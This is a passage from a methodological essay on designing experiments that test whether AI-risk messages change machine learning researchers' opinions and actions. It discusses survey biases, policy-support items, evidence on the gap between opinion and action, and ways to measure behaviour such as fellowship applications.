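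$$\Delta P = p_1 \, p_3 \, \Delta p_2 = 0.8 \times 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.048$$

Even complete certainty about the middle step would bring the total only to 0.24. The same rise of 0.2 has different effects elsewhere in the chain:

| Premise raised by 0.2 | Probability of catastrophe | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.12 | – |
| Capable systems (0.8 to 1.0) | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Resistance to shutdown (0.5 to 0.7) | 0.168 | 0.048 |
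| Failure to stop them (0.3 to 0.5) | 0.20 | 0.08 |

Messages can therefore achieve the most by addressing the premise a participant doubts most, if the participant is as easy to persuade on that premise as on the others. That may well not be the case.

Premise questions also need fewer participants. Detecting a 4.8-point rise in ratings of the conclusion, with an SD of 23, takes about 360 people per group. If ratings of the shutdown premise have an SD of 30, detecting the 20-point rise takes about 35 per group.

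The multiplication works only if each question assumes the earlier steps. Participants asked "Will AI systems resist being shut off?" may think about today's chatbots. The calculation needs the probability from a conditional question, such as "Suppose researchers build systems far more capable than people. How likely are those systems to resist being shut off?" Experimenters should ask about every step, including those the essay does not address, because a reader who comes to accept one premise may grow more doubtful of another. For example, someone might accept that systems will resist shutdown and decide that engineers will therefore confine them more carefully.

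It's also important to multiply each participant's premise probabilities together before averaging across participants. Field found that experts' beliefs cluster into two outlooks, AI as a controllable tool and AI as an uncontrollable agent. If half the participants give all three premises a probability of 0.9 and the other half give them all 0.1, each premise averages 0.5, and multiplying those averages gives 0.125. The average of the participants' own products is 0.365, nearly three times as high.

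Few people do this arithmetic when they give an overall estimate, and the chain leaves out other routes to catastrophe. Among Grace and Young's American participants, arguments about ordinary human processes getting out of hand raised estimates the most, while arguments about dangerous new agents did less well. So a participant's overall estimate may reasonably exceed the product of their estimates for the three premises. But if an essay about shutdown raises the overall estimate a lot without changing the estimate for the shutdown premise, something other than its argument, such as its tone, probably caused the rise.

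Researchers can also accept an argument without thinking anyone should act on it. Grace, Stewart and colleagues summarised Russell's case that advanced AI will give people "exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Of the AI researchers surveyed, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But in general, they did not consider it more valuable to work on today than other problems. A field-builder who wants to recruit should add a last premise to the list, that work on the problem is worth doing now, because many researchers seem to accept that the problem is important without accepting this.

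### Acquiescence and ceiling effects

Surveys usually measure premises with statements rated on an agree–disagree scale, which suffer from acquiescence bias, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. In Field's survey, 43% of experts agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated and 78% agreed that researchers should be concerned about those risks, so at least one expert in five agreed with both. Some may have done so because a risk can be exaggerated and still deserve attention, but acquiescence bias could also explain some of the overlap.

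*The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) used a scale with no protection against this. It measured how 1,800 people in the UK perceived AI risk by asking how much they agreed with four statements about job losses, loss of control over people's lives, military escalation and threats to humanity's existence. All four were warnings, so anyone who tends to agree with statements scores as worried. The average was 5.07 on a scale from 1 to 7, and no one can tell how much of that reflects worry rather than a tendency to agree. Answers to the four statements were strongly correlated, which researchers often take as a sign of a good scale, but a tendency to agree would produce the same pattern.

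The standard remedy is to word half the statements in the opposite direction. Suppose a participant's true level of concern on a five-point scale is $t$, and a habit of agreeing adds $a$ to every answer. A statement that AI is dangerous gets $t + a$. A statement that AI is safe gets $(6 - t) + a$, which experimenters reverse by subtracting it from 6. The average of the pair is

$$\frac{(t + a) + \big(6 - [(6 - t) + a]\big)}{2} = \frac{(t + a) + (t - a)}{2} = t$$

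and the bias disappears. Field included statements of both kinds, though not in equal numbers. Five play down the risks or the value of safety work and two point towards concern (the remaining two, on AI welfare and on whether current methods can produce AGI, do neither clearly). A simple average of the seven would make habitual agreers look slightly less concerned than they are.

Acquiescence does less harm in a randomised experiment than in an ordinary survey, because it raises both groups' answers about equally and cancels when experimenters subtract one average from the other. It would bias the treatment effect if the message itself made readers more agreeable. Experimenters can avoid the problem by replacing the agree–disagree format with "How likely is it that...?" and answers that run from very unlikely to very likely. Grace, Stewart and colleagues did this for several premises, including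 that at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would take actions to attain power. Of the eleven traits they asked about, this was the only one that the median researcher considered less likely than not, so there is plenty of room for a message to change minds.

Questions often leave little room for a message to raise the average, because so many participants already give the highest answer. This is called a ceiling effect. In AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely US voters, 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch. If a message persuaded one in five of the rest, agreement would rise to 88.8%, and experimenters would need about 2,200 people per group to detect the change. If agreement started at 50%, the same message would raise it to 60%, which they could detect with about 380 people per group.

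AI researchers' answers to several obvious questions are already near the top of the scale. Besides the 78% in Field's survey, 70% of the researchers Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023 said society should give safety research a higher priority. Field's statement that catastrophic risks are overstated would work better because its average response is close to the middle of the scale. The 2023 survey's question on the best pace of AI progress would also work better, since 35% of researchers preferred slower progress, 38% preferred faster, and 27% were content with the current speed. These figures are now some years old, so it would be sensible to check them in a short pilot with 30 or 40 researchers before the main experiment.

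### Policy support

Concern about a risk doesn't settle what someone wants to do about it, so the most effective message can depend on whether the outcome is concern or support for a policy, and on which policy. An experiment with 1,200 Americans compared fearful, hopeful and mixed appeals about AI risk with a control. The fearful appeal raised people's perception of the risk most. The hopeful appeal increased support for AI regulation most, because it also made people more confident that regulation would work. But the fearful appeal had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause in AI development.

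If the only question is whether participants support regulation, someone who fears AI but expects regulation to fail will answer like someone who isn't worried. Experimenters can find out why participants support or oppose each policy by asking, next to it, how much they think it would reduce the risk.

Comparisons of themes show even less agreement. For Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, the Seismic Foundation, which works on public engagement with AI risk, tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans. Instead of rating the messages, each participant saw four at a time, fifteen times over, and picked the most and least compelling. A simple score for a message is

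$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{times picked as most compelling} - \text{times picked as least compelling}}{\text{times shown}}$$

This method avoids both acquiescence and ceiling effects, because nobody can put every message at the top. Messages about jobs came first, those about children also did very well, and those about existential risk came last.

The study aimed to find messages that would lead people to sign a petition or contact a representative, but it used "compelling", the same word that misled Grace and Young. It also had no group that saw no message, so it can rank the eighteen messages but can't show that any of them changed an opinion. Existential risk could rank last and still have raised concern. Each theme had only three messages, and a single unpopular one lowered the average for mental health. Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the poor results for existential risk to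 people's avoidance of thoughts about death, their weak grasp of exponential growth and the lack of connection to their own lives. The study didn't test those explanations, and the last two may fit AI researchers poorly.

Social Change Lab, a UK organisation that researches social movements, found a different order in a preregistered randomised trial in March 2026. After 3,467 British adults had read about various harms from AI, it scored each harm by their willingness to act. Environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, harms to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. The scores appear to be relative to the highest-scoring harm, so 14 doesn't mean that 14% were willing to act. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action, which suggests that asking only about worry would miss the most relevant emotion. But autonomous weapons ranked first when the outcome was seeing AI as a threat,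 according to Social Change Lab research described in Transformer's *'Scream if you want to move slower!'*, a report on a London protest.

| Who took part | Outcome measure | Most effective message |
|---|---|---|
| 1,200 Americans | Perceived risk | Fear |
| 1,200 Americans | Support for AI regulation | Hope |
| 1,200 Americans | Support for a six-month pause | Fear |
| 1,063 Americans (Trippenbach and colleagues) | Choice of most compelling message | Jobs |
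| 3,467 British adults (Social Change Lab) | Willingness to act | Environmental harms |
| British research described by Transformer | Seeing AI as a threat | Autonomous weapons |

The studies differ in country, date and method as well as outcome, so we can't attribute all the differences between their results to the outcome measure. In the fear-and-hope experiment, though, the participants and texts stayed the same, and which text did best still depended on the outcome measured. None of these studies tested AI researchers, and the participants in Gates and Burns's pilot disliked an emphasis on fears, so a frightening text could well do worse with AI researchers than it did with the public.

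### Support items and forced choices

The simplest way to measure policy support is to describe a proposal and ask whether the participant favours it. It is easy to agree with such a proposal when the question doesn't mention its drawbacks or the alternatives. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 82% of likely voters agreed that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control. The poll also included a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, to last until research proves them safe. The ban was chosen by 63% when the alternative was no regulation, but by only 21% when the alternative was mandatory safety standards.

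The agree–disagree statement and the ban aren't quite the same proposal. The poll's questions about local data centres allow a cleaner comparison, because the ban was worded identically in both. In those questions, 57% of voters chose a ban when the alternative was data centres with no AI-specific rules, but 38% did when the alternative was data centres with safety requirements and other guardrails. A policy's popularity therefore depends on the alternative, and a forced choice can inflate support for a proposal as easily as an agree–disagree item does. For example, 78% of voters chose mandatory standards over no regulation, a larger share than backed any of the three oversight proposals that voters simply supported or opposed.

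A useful forced choice for researchers sets a proposal against the option its opponents would really defend and states what it would cost. For example, participants might choose between two rules for a conference:

- Papers that describe dangerous capabilities must pass an outside safety review, which delays publication by two months.
- Authors decide for themselves whether such papers need a review, and publication isn't delayed.

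Experimenters can randomly vary the delay, so that some participants see two weeks and others six months. If half of the control group would accept a delay of one month and half of the message group would accept six weeks, the message has increased the delay that half of participants would accept by about two weeks. That is much easier to interpret than a rise of 0.2 on a seven-point scale.

The wording should also address objections unrelated to the message. When Grace and colleagues asked researchers about the best pace of AI progress, they told them to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally. Without that instruction, a researcher who wants the whole field to slow down might oppose a slowdown for fear that only the careful labs would obey it.

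A survey question can contain an unwanted assumption. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, asked researchers how important it was for tech companies and governments to manage thirteen AI issues carefully. Risks from competition between the US and China came last by a wide margin. The survey team suspected that some researchers took those risks seriously but didn't think companies and governments could reduce them by careful management. A "not sure" option helps because people who reject the question's assumption can choose it. Experimenters should compare how many people choose it in each group, since a message may lead people who had no opinion to form one.

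### Policies researchers can carry out themselves

Most polls on AI policy are about laws, and machine learning researchers have little more influence over laws than other voters do. They have much more say over what their own group publishes, which projects it takes on and how their conferences treat risky work. Questions about these decisions are better outcome measures for this population, and participants may answer them more carefully because the decisions affect them.

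Zhang and colleagues asked 524 researchers about several such decisions in 2019, before large language models had changed the field, so the percentages are mainly useful as examples. 59% agreed that research institutions should discuss the ethical implications of work before publishing it. Support was higher among researchers who knew more about AI safety or wanted it to have a higher priority. But 84% also said that authors must always share a high-level description of their methods, and a review can do little if it can never stop a method from being published. Only 22% said that trained models must always be shared.

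Questions on the following decisions would suit an experiment on AI risk messages:

- Review before publication, including whether reviewers could delay a paper or remove details from it.
- Release of trained models, and what evidence of danger would justify keeping one private.
- Conference rules. NeurIPS required authors to submit impact statements in 2020 and rejected four papers on ethical grounds that year.
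- The share of a research group's computing budget that should go to safety tests.
- Refusal of particular projects, such as training a system to improve its own successors.

For the last of these, the survey by Zhang and colleagues offers a good format. Researchers who opposed work on a military application were asked what they would do if their organisation took it up, with options from avoiding the project to resigning. On lethal autonomous weapons, 31% of all respondents said they would resign or threaten to, and 25% said they would speak out publicly. These answers separate mild disapproval from strong opposition, but they are only people's predictions of their own behaviour. If a real version of the action exists, experimenters can offer it straight after the question. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) asked people how far they supported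 a petition and then invited them to sign it.

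## Check whether changed opinions lead to changed actions

Experimenters who record only opinions treat them as a surrogate outcome, an early and easy measurement that stands in for a later, more important one. A rating of concern taken ten minutes after someone reads an essay is a useful surrogate for a fellowship application only if the essays that raise concern also lead to applications. Without tests of this link among AI researchers, the best evidence comes from the UK public, on subjects such as pig farming and voting systems. That evidence gives experimenters little reason to rely on opinions alone.

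### Real petitions and donations

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, by Kobi Hackenburg, Luke Hewitt and colleagues, describes two experiments with 14,779 UK adults. Each participant rated their support for one of eight real petitions and for the organisation behind it, then had a text conversation of about seven minutes with an AI model. Most talked to a model instructed to persuade them to sign. About a fifth, the control group, discussed a neutral subject such as recycling. Participants then rated the petition again and had the chance to sign it. They counted as having signed only if they entered their name and email address on a separate website and agreed to receive updates from the organisation.

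In the first experiment, in September 2025, persuasion raised the share of participants who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points. The persuaded group also gave the organisation 8p more of their bonus for taking part, and they were 11.3 points more likely to let the organisation keep the money they had raised rather than send it to another charity. They clicked slightly more in a dull task that earned money for the organisation (2.3 extra clicks out of a possible 100), but that result depended on a single petition. In the second experiment, in March 2026, persuasion raised the share who signed by 19.7 points.

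In the second experiment, actions changed more than opinions did. Support for the petition rose by 0.15 SD, while the share of participants who signed it rose by 19.7 percentage points. A yes-or-no outcome has an SD of at most 0.5, so the rise in signing was at least 0.39 SD. The effect on behaviour was therefore more than twice the effect on opinion, although people often expect it to be smaller.

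The first experiment also compared 15 versions of the conversation (five AI models, each with three kinds of instruction), and the second compared eight persuasion strategies. A version's effect on support was at most weakly correlated with its effect on signatures (0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second), which suggests that opinion was a poor surrogate for signing.

Facts about the issue changed opinions much more than actions. In the first experiment, they raised support by 0.20 SD, against 0.07 for a random mix of other approaches, but the two raised signing by about the same amount (12 and 13 points). In the second, facts were among the best strategies for changing attitudes but came last of the eight on signing, though they still raised it by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised signing by 21.2 points, leading them through a series of growing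 commitments by 20.6, and letting the model combine all the strategies by 23.7. An experimenter who chose a strategy by its effect on attitudes could have missed as many as seven signatures per hundred people.

### What 15 and 8 versions can show

A correlation across 15 or eight versions is a very rough estimate, however many people took part in each. Statisticians calculate its margin of error by converting the correlation $r$ to a scale on which the error depends only on the number of versions, $k$:

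$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad \text{standard error of } z = \frac{1}{\sqrt{k-3}}$$

The 95% interval for the correlation between changes in opinion and changes in action is −0.47 to 0.55 in the first experiment and −0.60 to 0.79 in the second. For an 80% chance of detecting a correlation, its true value would have to be about 0.67 with 15 versions and 0.85 with eight. Pooling the two results gives a correlation of 0.09, with an interval of −0.37 to 0.51. A very strong link is therefore unlikely, but the data are compatible with a moderate correlation of 0.4, which would make opinions a weak but usable guide to actions.

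Chance variation in each version's measured effect also pulls the correlation towards zero. This was a fairly minor problem in the second experiment, because the eight strategies' effects on signing clearly differed by more than chance would produce. The published test statistic implies that about 69% of the variation between them was real, so noise in the signing effects would shrink a true correlation of 0.5 to about 0.42.

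A related finding is stronger evidence that opinion and action respond to different things. After the conversation, participants said how much they had learned from it. In the first experiment, versions with higher reported learning also tended to change attitudes more (a correlation of 0.87), but the correlation between reported learning and signing was −0.15. The interval around −0.15 runs from about −0.6 to 0.4, which rules out a link nearly as strong as the one with attitudes. The second experiment gave almost identical correlations, 0.85 and −0.16, but it adds less evidence because it had only eight versions.

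### Evidence that favours opinion measures

Later experiments by an overlapping team look more encouraging. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that AI models beat professional canvassers from a UK fundraising firm at changing views and raising money. On policy questions, the canvassers moved people's agreement by 6.9 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI models moved it by 5.9 points more than the canvassers did. In the donation experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the firm had raised money for years. The canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6p and the AI by 21.3p.

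The persuader that was better at changing views was therefore also better at getting people to donate. But this comparison involves only two kinds of persuader, and the AI used a different approach for each task. It was instructed to provide information on the policy questions and to explain what an individual gift would achieve when asking for donations, an approach that had worked in the petition experiments. So Hackenburg and colleagues showed that a capable persuader can do better at either task when its approach is designed for that task, but they did not test whether a conversation designed to change views would also raise money.

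The main evidence on the other side is much broader. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* (O'Keefe, 2021) drew on 317 studies of 22 ways to vary a message and found that the relative effectiveness of messages was "strikingly similar" whether measured by attitudes, intentions or behaviour. If that holds for AI risk messages, an experimenter can choose between two essays by measuring which one changes readers' opinions more.

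The similarity may partly reflect how little such variations matter. In *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021) reviewed 1,149 studies of choices such as whether to stress gains or losses and whether to mention the opposing case. On average, these choices made little difference. When two versions of a message barely differ on any outcome, the results for attitudes and behaviour will look alike. The similarity is reassuring for an experimenter choosing between two wordings of an essay, but less so for one choosing between an essay and an invitation to a reading group, which probably differ more than the messages in most of those studies.

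### Why the best message for opinions can lose on actions

A message can affect an action by changing an opinion, but it can also do so in other ways. A simple model keeps the two apart:

$$\Delta A = b\,\Delta O + c$$

Here $\Delta O$ is the message's effect on opinion, $b$ is how much action changes for each unit of opinion, and $c$ is any effect on action that doesn't pass through opinion. Suppose each extra SD of concern leads four more researchers in a hundred to join a reading group. An essay that raises concern by 0.3 SD, and affects joining in no other way, will add 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 members per hundred. A short email that raises concern by only 0.05 SD, but tells people where and when the group meets, might add 0.2 through concern and another 3 because it makes joining easy. The email would then add 3.2 members per hundred in total, more than the essay, even though the essay has six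 times the effect on opinion.

Ranking messages by opinion works if $c$ is about the same for all of them. In the petition experiments it probably wasn't, because some strategies helped people to plan or commit themselves and others gave them facts. In *Museums as Policy Tools* (2026), almost the whole effect seems to have come from $c$. People who took a specially designed museum tour donated more than the control group, with no detectable change in their attitudes to migration. The control group enjoyed its tour more, which is a reason not to choose texts by how much readers like them. The evidence is weak, because each guide led only one kind of tour and the difference in donations could be due to a good guide.

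The value of $c$ can also be negative. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tested 11 interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries and measured four outcomes. A control group read a passage of literature. The most effective intervention was different for each of the first three outcomes, and none of the 11 improved the fourth:

| Outcome | Best intervention | Its effect on this outcome | Its effect on tree planting |
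|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change (0–100) | Making the problem feel close to home | +2.3 | Negative |
| Support for climate policy (0–100) | Writing a letter to a future generation | +2.6 | Negative |
| Willingness to share a climate message online | Text that provoked negative emotions | +12.1 points | Negative |
| Trees planted by doing a tedious number task | None | – | – |

The three interventions that did best on belief, policy support and willingness to share all appeared to reduce tree planting, the only outcome that took effort. An experimenter who had measured only the first three outcomes would have recommended these interventions.

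The interventions that reduced tree planting also took the longest, which may explain much of this result. People who had already spent several minutes writing a letter may not have wanted to search through numbers as well. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for time spent, five of the shorter interventions raised tree planting, though that analysis was exploratory and some of the negative effects remained. Experimenters who give researchers a long essay and immediately ask for an effortful action risk the same problem. Giving the control group a text of the same length, as is usual, removes most of it.

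Within each of the 12 groups in the climate data, people who supported climate policy more also planted more trees, but this correlation doesn't show that making someone more supportive will lead them to plant more. If worried researchers are more likely to join a reading group, the reason may be that they have friends in AI safety who both worry them and invite them along, and making other researchers worry would not give them friends like that.

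### From intention to action

An intention usually comes between an opinion and an action, and many experimenters measure the intention but not the action. *Communicating the health implications of global environmental change*, a review of experiments and other studies on environmental messages, covered 24 studies with an outcome it classed as behaviour. Only 10 recorded what people did, and the rest asked what they intended to do.

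The drop from intention to action can be very large, as the biggest experiment on AI messages and petitions shows. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced fictitious statement by a politician about AI, automation and jobs, while others read no statement. Participants then said whether politicians should intervene and whether they would sign one of three petitions on Change.org.

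In a survey by Battiston and colleagues, almost 43% of respondents said they would sign a petition. At the end of the survey they got a link to the petition they had chosen, and 320 people signed, about 3% of the sample. So only about one in 15 of those who had said they would sign did so. The delay probably reduced the number of signatures. Battiston and colleagues had wanted to put the link next to the question, but the polling company didn't allow it.

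The statements' effects on opinion and on willingness to sign also came apart:

| Statement | Believes politicians should intervene | Willing to sign any petition |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | +6.7 points | +0.8 (could be chance) |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |

The pessimistic statement, the closest of the three to an AI risk message, clearly increased demand for government action. Its effect on willingness to sign could be anywhere from a drop of about 2 points to a rise of about 3. The balanced statement moved the two outcomes in opposite directions. It stressed that the future was uncertain, which may have made people think the problem deserved attention but left them unsure what to ask for. Field-builders who prefer balanced introductions for accuracy should check whether researchers respond the same way.

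Battiston and colleagues couldn't match the signatures on Change.org to the statements people had read, so nobody knows whether any statement changed how many people actually signed. Willingness to sign is only an intention, and the statements were about jobs and wages rather than catastrophe.

In other areas, the average relationship between intention and action is stronger. *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) combined 47 experiments in which a randomly assigned treatment had significantly strengthened people's intentions. Intentions rose by 0.66 SD on average, and behaviour changed by 0.36 SD, a little over half as much. Sheeran and Webb stress in *The Intention-Behavior Gap* that correlations between intentions and behaviour can't show how much behaviour will change when intentions do, and that only experiments of this kind can.

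That ratio gives a rough estimate of what to expect from researchers. Suppose a message raises the intention to apply for a safety fellowship by 0.2 SD, and 5% of the control group apply. If the effect on behaviour is a bit over half as large, it is about 0.11 SD. The SD of a yes-or-no outcome with a 5% rate is $\sqrt{0.05 \times 0.95} \approx 0.22$, so applications would rise by about 0.11 × 0.22 = 2.4 percentage points, to 7.4%. Experimenters would need about 400 people per group to detect the change in intention and about 1,600 to detect the change in applications. This estimate is probably optimistic, because the ratio comes from experiments that had succeeded in changing intentions, mostly for actions unlike a career move, and a message about AI risk may change concern without changing intentions.

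### Researchers in 2022

The only figures on whether AI researchers who changed their opinions then reported acting on them come from 97 interviews that Gates held in February and March 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. Nearly all the interviewees had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML. The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Gates presented arguments for AI risk, discussed the researchers' objections and asked many of them whether they would work on alignment.

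Five to six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the interviewees and got 82 replies. Of those who replied, 51% said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15%, or about 12 people, said it had caused them to take new actions at work. None of those 12 were among the 13 interviewees who had expressed interest in alignment research during the interview.

With such small numbers, a result like this can easily arise by chance. If all 13 answered the follow-up, and each had the same 15% chance of reporting a new action as everyone else, the probability that none would do so is

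$$0.85^{13} \approx 0.12$$

The data don't show that interested researchers were less likely to act, but they make it hard to believe that interest strongly predicted later action. If interest had doubled the chance of acting to 30%, all 13 interested researchers would have reported no action only about 1% of the time.

The measure of interest also has flaws. Gates asked about alignment work less often when a researcher had rejected the arguments, so some of the 12 who later acted may never have been asked. Gates also came to suspect that interviewees took the question to be about whether they were free to change topics and whether alignment was close enough to their own work. A researcher could truthfully say no for either reason and still mention the arguments to a colleague later.

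Some interviewees also said whether they had changed their mind about anything during the conversation. The answer correlated at 0.49 with a lasting change in beliefs, but at only 0.15 with new actions. This looks like the pattern in the petition experiments, but some of the gap is arithmetical. About 41% of those who answered said they had changed their mind, while only 15% of researchers reported a new action. Even if everyone who acted had changed their mind, most of the people who changed their mind would not have acted, and the correlation could not have exceeded

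$$\sqrt{\frac{0.15 \times 0.59}{0.85 \times 0.41}} \approx 0.5$$

For lasting beliefs, the same calculation gives a ceiling of about 0.8. The link with action is still weaker after allowing for this, though the difference is smaller. None of the interviewees who said they had not changed their mind reported a new action. This would fit the idea that a change of mind helps cause action but is rarely enough on its own.

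The interviews had no control group, so the 51% and the 15% are not treatment effects. The researchers were also reporting to the person who had interviewed them, and they decided for themselves what counted as "new actions". The study still suggests how much the choice of outcome could matter for this population, because the same conversations look more than three times as successful when judged by beliefs as when judged by actions.

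### Match the question to the action

Psychologists have a well-tested explanation for why some attitudes predict behaviour poorly. Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein argued in the 1970s that an attitude predicts an action best when both are equally specific about the behaviour, its target, the setting and the time. Someone's view of AI risk is an attitude to a topic, whereas applying to a particular fellowship is a single action with a deadline. Whether they apply also depends on their savings, supervisor and family.

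The following statements come steadily closer to that action:

1. Advanced AI could cause a catastrophe.
2. Machine learning researchers should do more work on safety.
3. I would like to work on safety myself.
4. I intend to apply to MATS before this year's deadline.

Experimenters who want a survey answer that predicts applications should include the fourth statement. The first is still worth including because it shows whether respondents took in the argument, but it is unlikely to predict who applies.

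The principle also works in the other direction. General concern predicts a total of many different actions better than it predicts any one of them, because the accidents that affect single actions tend to cancel out. If concern correlates at $r$ with each of $k$ equally variable actions, and the actions correlate at $\rho$ with one another, the correlation between concern and the total is

$$r_{\text{total}} = r\sqrt{\frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}}$$

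If general concern has a correlation of $r = 0.15$ with each of ten actions, and the actions have a correlation of $\rho = 0.1$ with each other, then concern has a correlation of 0.34 with the ten actions combined, more than double its correlation with a single action. So experimenters mainly interested in general concern should compare it with a broad record of what participants did over the following year, such as papers read, talks attended, students advised and applications sent.

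Specific questions solve only part of the problem. Battiston and colleagues asked people about a particular petition only minutes before they could sign it, and most of those who said yes didn't sign. In the petition experiments, participants rated the same petition they would later see, yet the conversations that raised those ratings most did not reliably produce the most signatures. Matching the question to the action makes it easier to predict which people will act, but it doesn't guarantee that the most persuasive text will get the most people to act.

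### Persuading and mobilising

Political scientists distinguish persuading people, which means changing what they think, from mobilising them, which means getting those who already agree to act. This difference matters for measurement. In the petition experiments, conversations changed attitudes mostly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, but increased signing mostly among people who already supported it. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues checked whether supporters' attitudes were already too close to the top of the scale to rise, and concluded that this didn't explain the pattern.

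Climate campaigners face a similar situation. In the United States, 73% of people believe that climate change is happening, and Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reply to Loh and Ren* that mobilising believers may be more effective than converting the minority who deny it. Among Americans who are alarmed about the climate, 46% say they would be willing to take part in activism but only 34% do, according to *Role model narratives are underutilized in Instagram and TikTok climate action posts*. Messages can shift behaviour in such groups. In *Mobilising climate action with moral appeals in a smartphone-based 8-week field experiment*, people who received moral arguments for acting recorded civic and political climate actions at a rate 34% higher than the control group, although the actions were self-reported.

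AI researchers may well be in a similar position. Most of the experts in Field's survey thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but far fewer work on them. Another essay on why AI is dangerous may be the wrong message for the many who agree but have not acted. Almost all the interviewees who told Gates they might be interested in alignment said they would need more knowledge of it, a more specific research question, or some incentive. A list of open problems close to a researcher's own speciality could lead to more new projects than a better argument would, but a survey question about concern would not detect that effect.

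Persuasion is still useful, particularly with researchers who reject the arguments. *Matching the Intervention to Its Intended Outcome* (2025) suggests that when an audience already holds beliefs that conflict with the message, messages about beliefs become more relevant, and possibly more effective than appeals to attitudes or behaviour. For field-builders who want to redirect careers, mobilising may mainly speed up people who would have acted anyway, like the 85 BlueDot alumni who already hoped to work on safety.

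Experimenters can test both kinds of message at once by randomising them independently. Half of the participants read an argument for AI risk and the other half read a control text. A random half of each group also gets an invitation to a specific next step, such as a reading group on safety problems in their own subfield. The experimenters then record concern and sign-ups. Everyone needs some way to sign up, so people who don't get the invitation should see the same reading group in a plain list of events. If the argument raises concern but just as many invited participants sign up without reading it, the argument has changed opinions without leading to more action.

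This design needs fewer people than you might expect for four groups, because every participant helps to test both the argument and the invitation. With 582 researchers, the number who answered the 2024 survey on AI and subjective experience, experimenters would have about an 80% chance of detecting a rise in sign-ups from 10% to 18% caused by either one. They should ask about participants' views before the message and report the results separately for those who already agreed and those who didn't. The separate results will be rough in a sample of that size, but they can give a first indication of whether the argument works mainly on sceptics and the invitation mainly on people already convinced.

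## Build measures of action, from sign-ups to fellowship applications

Experimenters can record actions ranging from clicking a link to signing up for a reading group to changing jobs. A click takes a second and may reflect only boredom, while few people will change jobs whatever they read. Most of the useful measures lie between these two.

### From a click to a new job

These actions run roughly from the cheapest for the participant to the most expensive:

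| Action | What it suggests | How to verify it | What else affects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a link | Curiosity | A unique link for each participant | Boredom, wording of the link |
| Requesting a paper | Willingness to read more | The request, and whether they open the file | Relevance to current work |
| Joining a mailing list | Openness to further contact | Confirmation from their own address | Full inboxes |
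| Booking a call | Willingness to give up some time | The adviser's record that the call happened | Time zones, teaching hours |
| Attending a reading group | Sustained interest | Attendance at each meeting | Location, eligibility, meeting times |
| Signing a public letter | Willingness to take a public position | The published name, confirmed from a work address | Employer's rules, who else has signed |
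| Applying to a fellowship | Serious interest in safety work | Programme records, matched with consent | Deadlines, pay, visas, career stage |
| Starting a project | A change in research | Papers, code, grant proposals | Funding, supervisors |
| Changing jobs | A change of career | Public profiles | Vacancies, family, location |

The order of actions from least to most demanding differs from person to person. Signing a letter takes a minute, but an employee of a company it criticises may risk more by signing than by spending eight evenings in a reading group. For a tenured professor, the reading group is probably more demanding.

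Clicks are the easiest action to record and the least informative. Software that screens emails for malware often opens links, so even a click on a unique link may not come from a person. It's safer to count a step that only a person would take, such as choosing which of three papers to receive. Experimenters who rely on a programme's own web tracking can also miss applicants. For example, visitors to BlueDot's *Technical AI Safety* course page can refuse the cookies that link visits to applications, so someone who refuses them and then applies would be missing from the count. A code in the application form avoids this problem.

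A booked call is more informative, and bookings provide the best figures on how machine learning researchers respond to an unexpected offer. The share who responded to Arkose's cold emails fell from 2.9% to 1.7% after a new director took over. Arkose gave two reasons unrelated to the offer. It had already contacted the people it thought most likely to be interested, and the new director worked on UK time, so Americans could only book calls in their mornings. In a randomised experiment both groups would see the same calendar, so inconvenient hours wouldn't bias the comparison, but they would leave fewer bookings to compare.

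It is harder to establish what people do after a call. After 223 calls, Arkose had only 12 replies to its six-month form, though some of the calls may have been less than six months old. Three of the 12 respondents had done research they wouldn't otherwise have done, and five had applied for new jobs because of the call. Those five are 42% of respondents, but would be only about 2% of everyone called if nobody else had applied. Programme records would narrow that range much better than another reminder email.

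New research projects leave a public trace, but a search of conference proceedings would miss some of it. In MATS's survey of its alumni, 68% had published alignment research, most commonly as a post on the online forum LessWrong (45%). Experimenters should search the same places for both groups, and someone who doesn't know which group an author was in should decide whether each item counts as safety research.

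### Reading groups and fellowships in 2026

The word "fellowship" covers very different commitments. The "AI Safety Fundamentals Fellowship" listed in MIT AI Alignment's *Get Involved* is an eight-week reading group. In term time, sections of about ten people meet weekly over a free dinner, with no work between meetings. An experimenter who asks "Have you applied for an AI safety fellowship?" would count an application to this group the same as one for a five-month research post in Berkeley.

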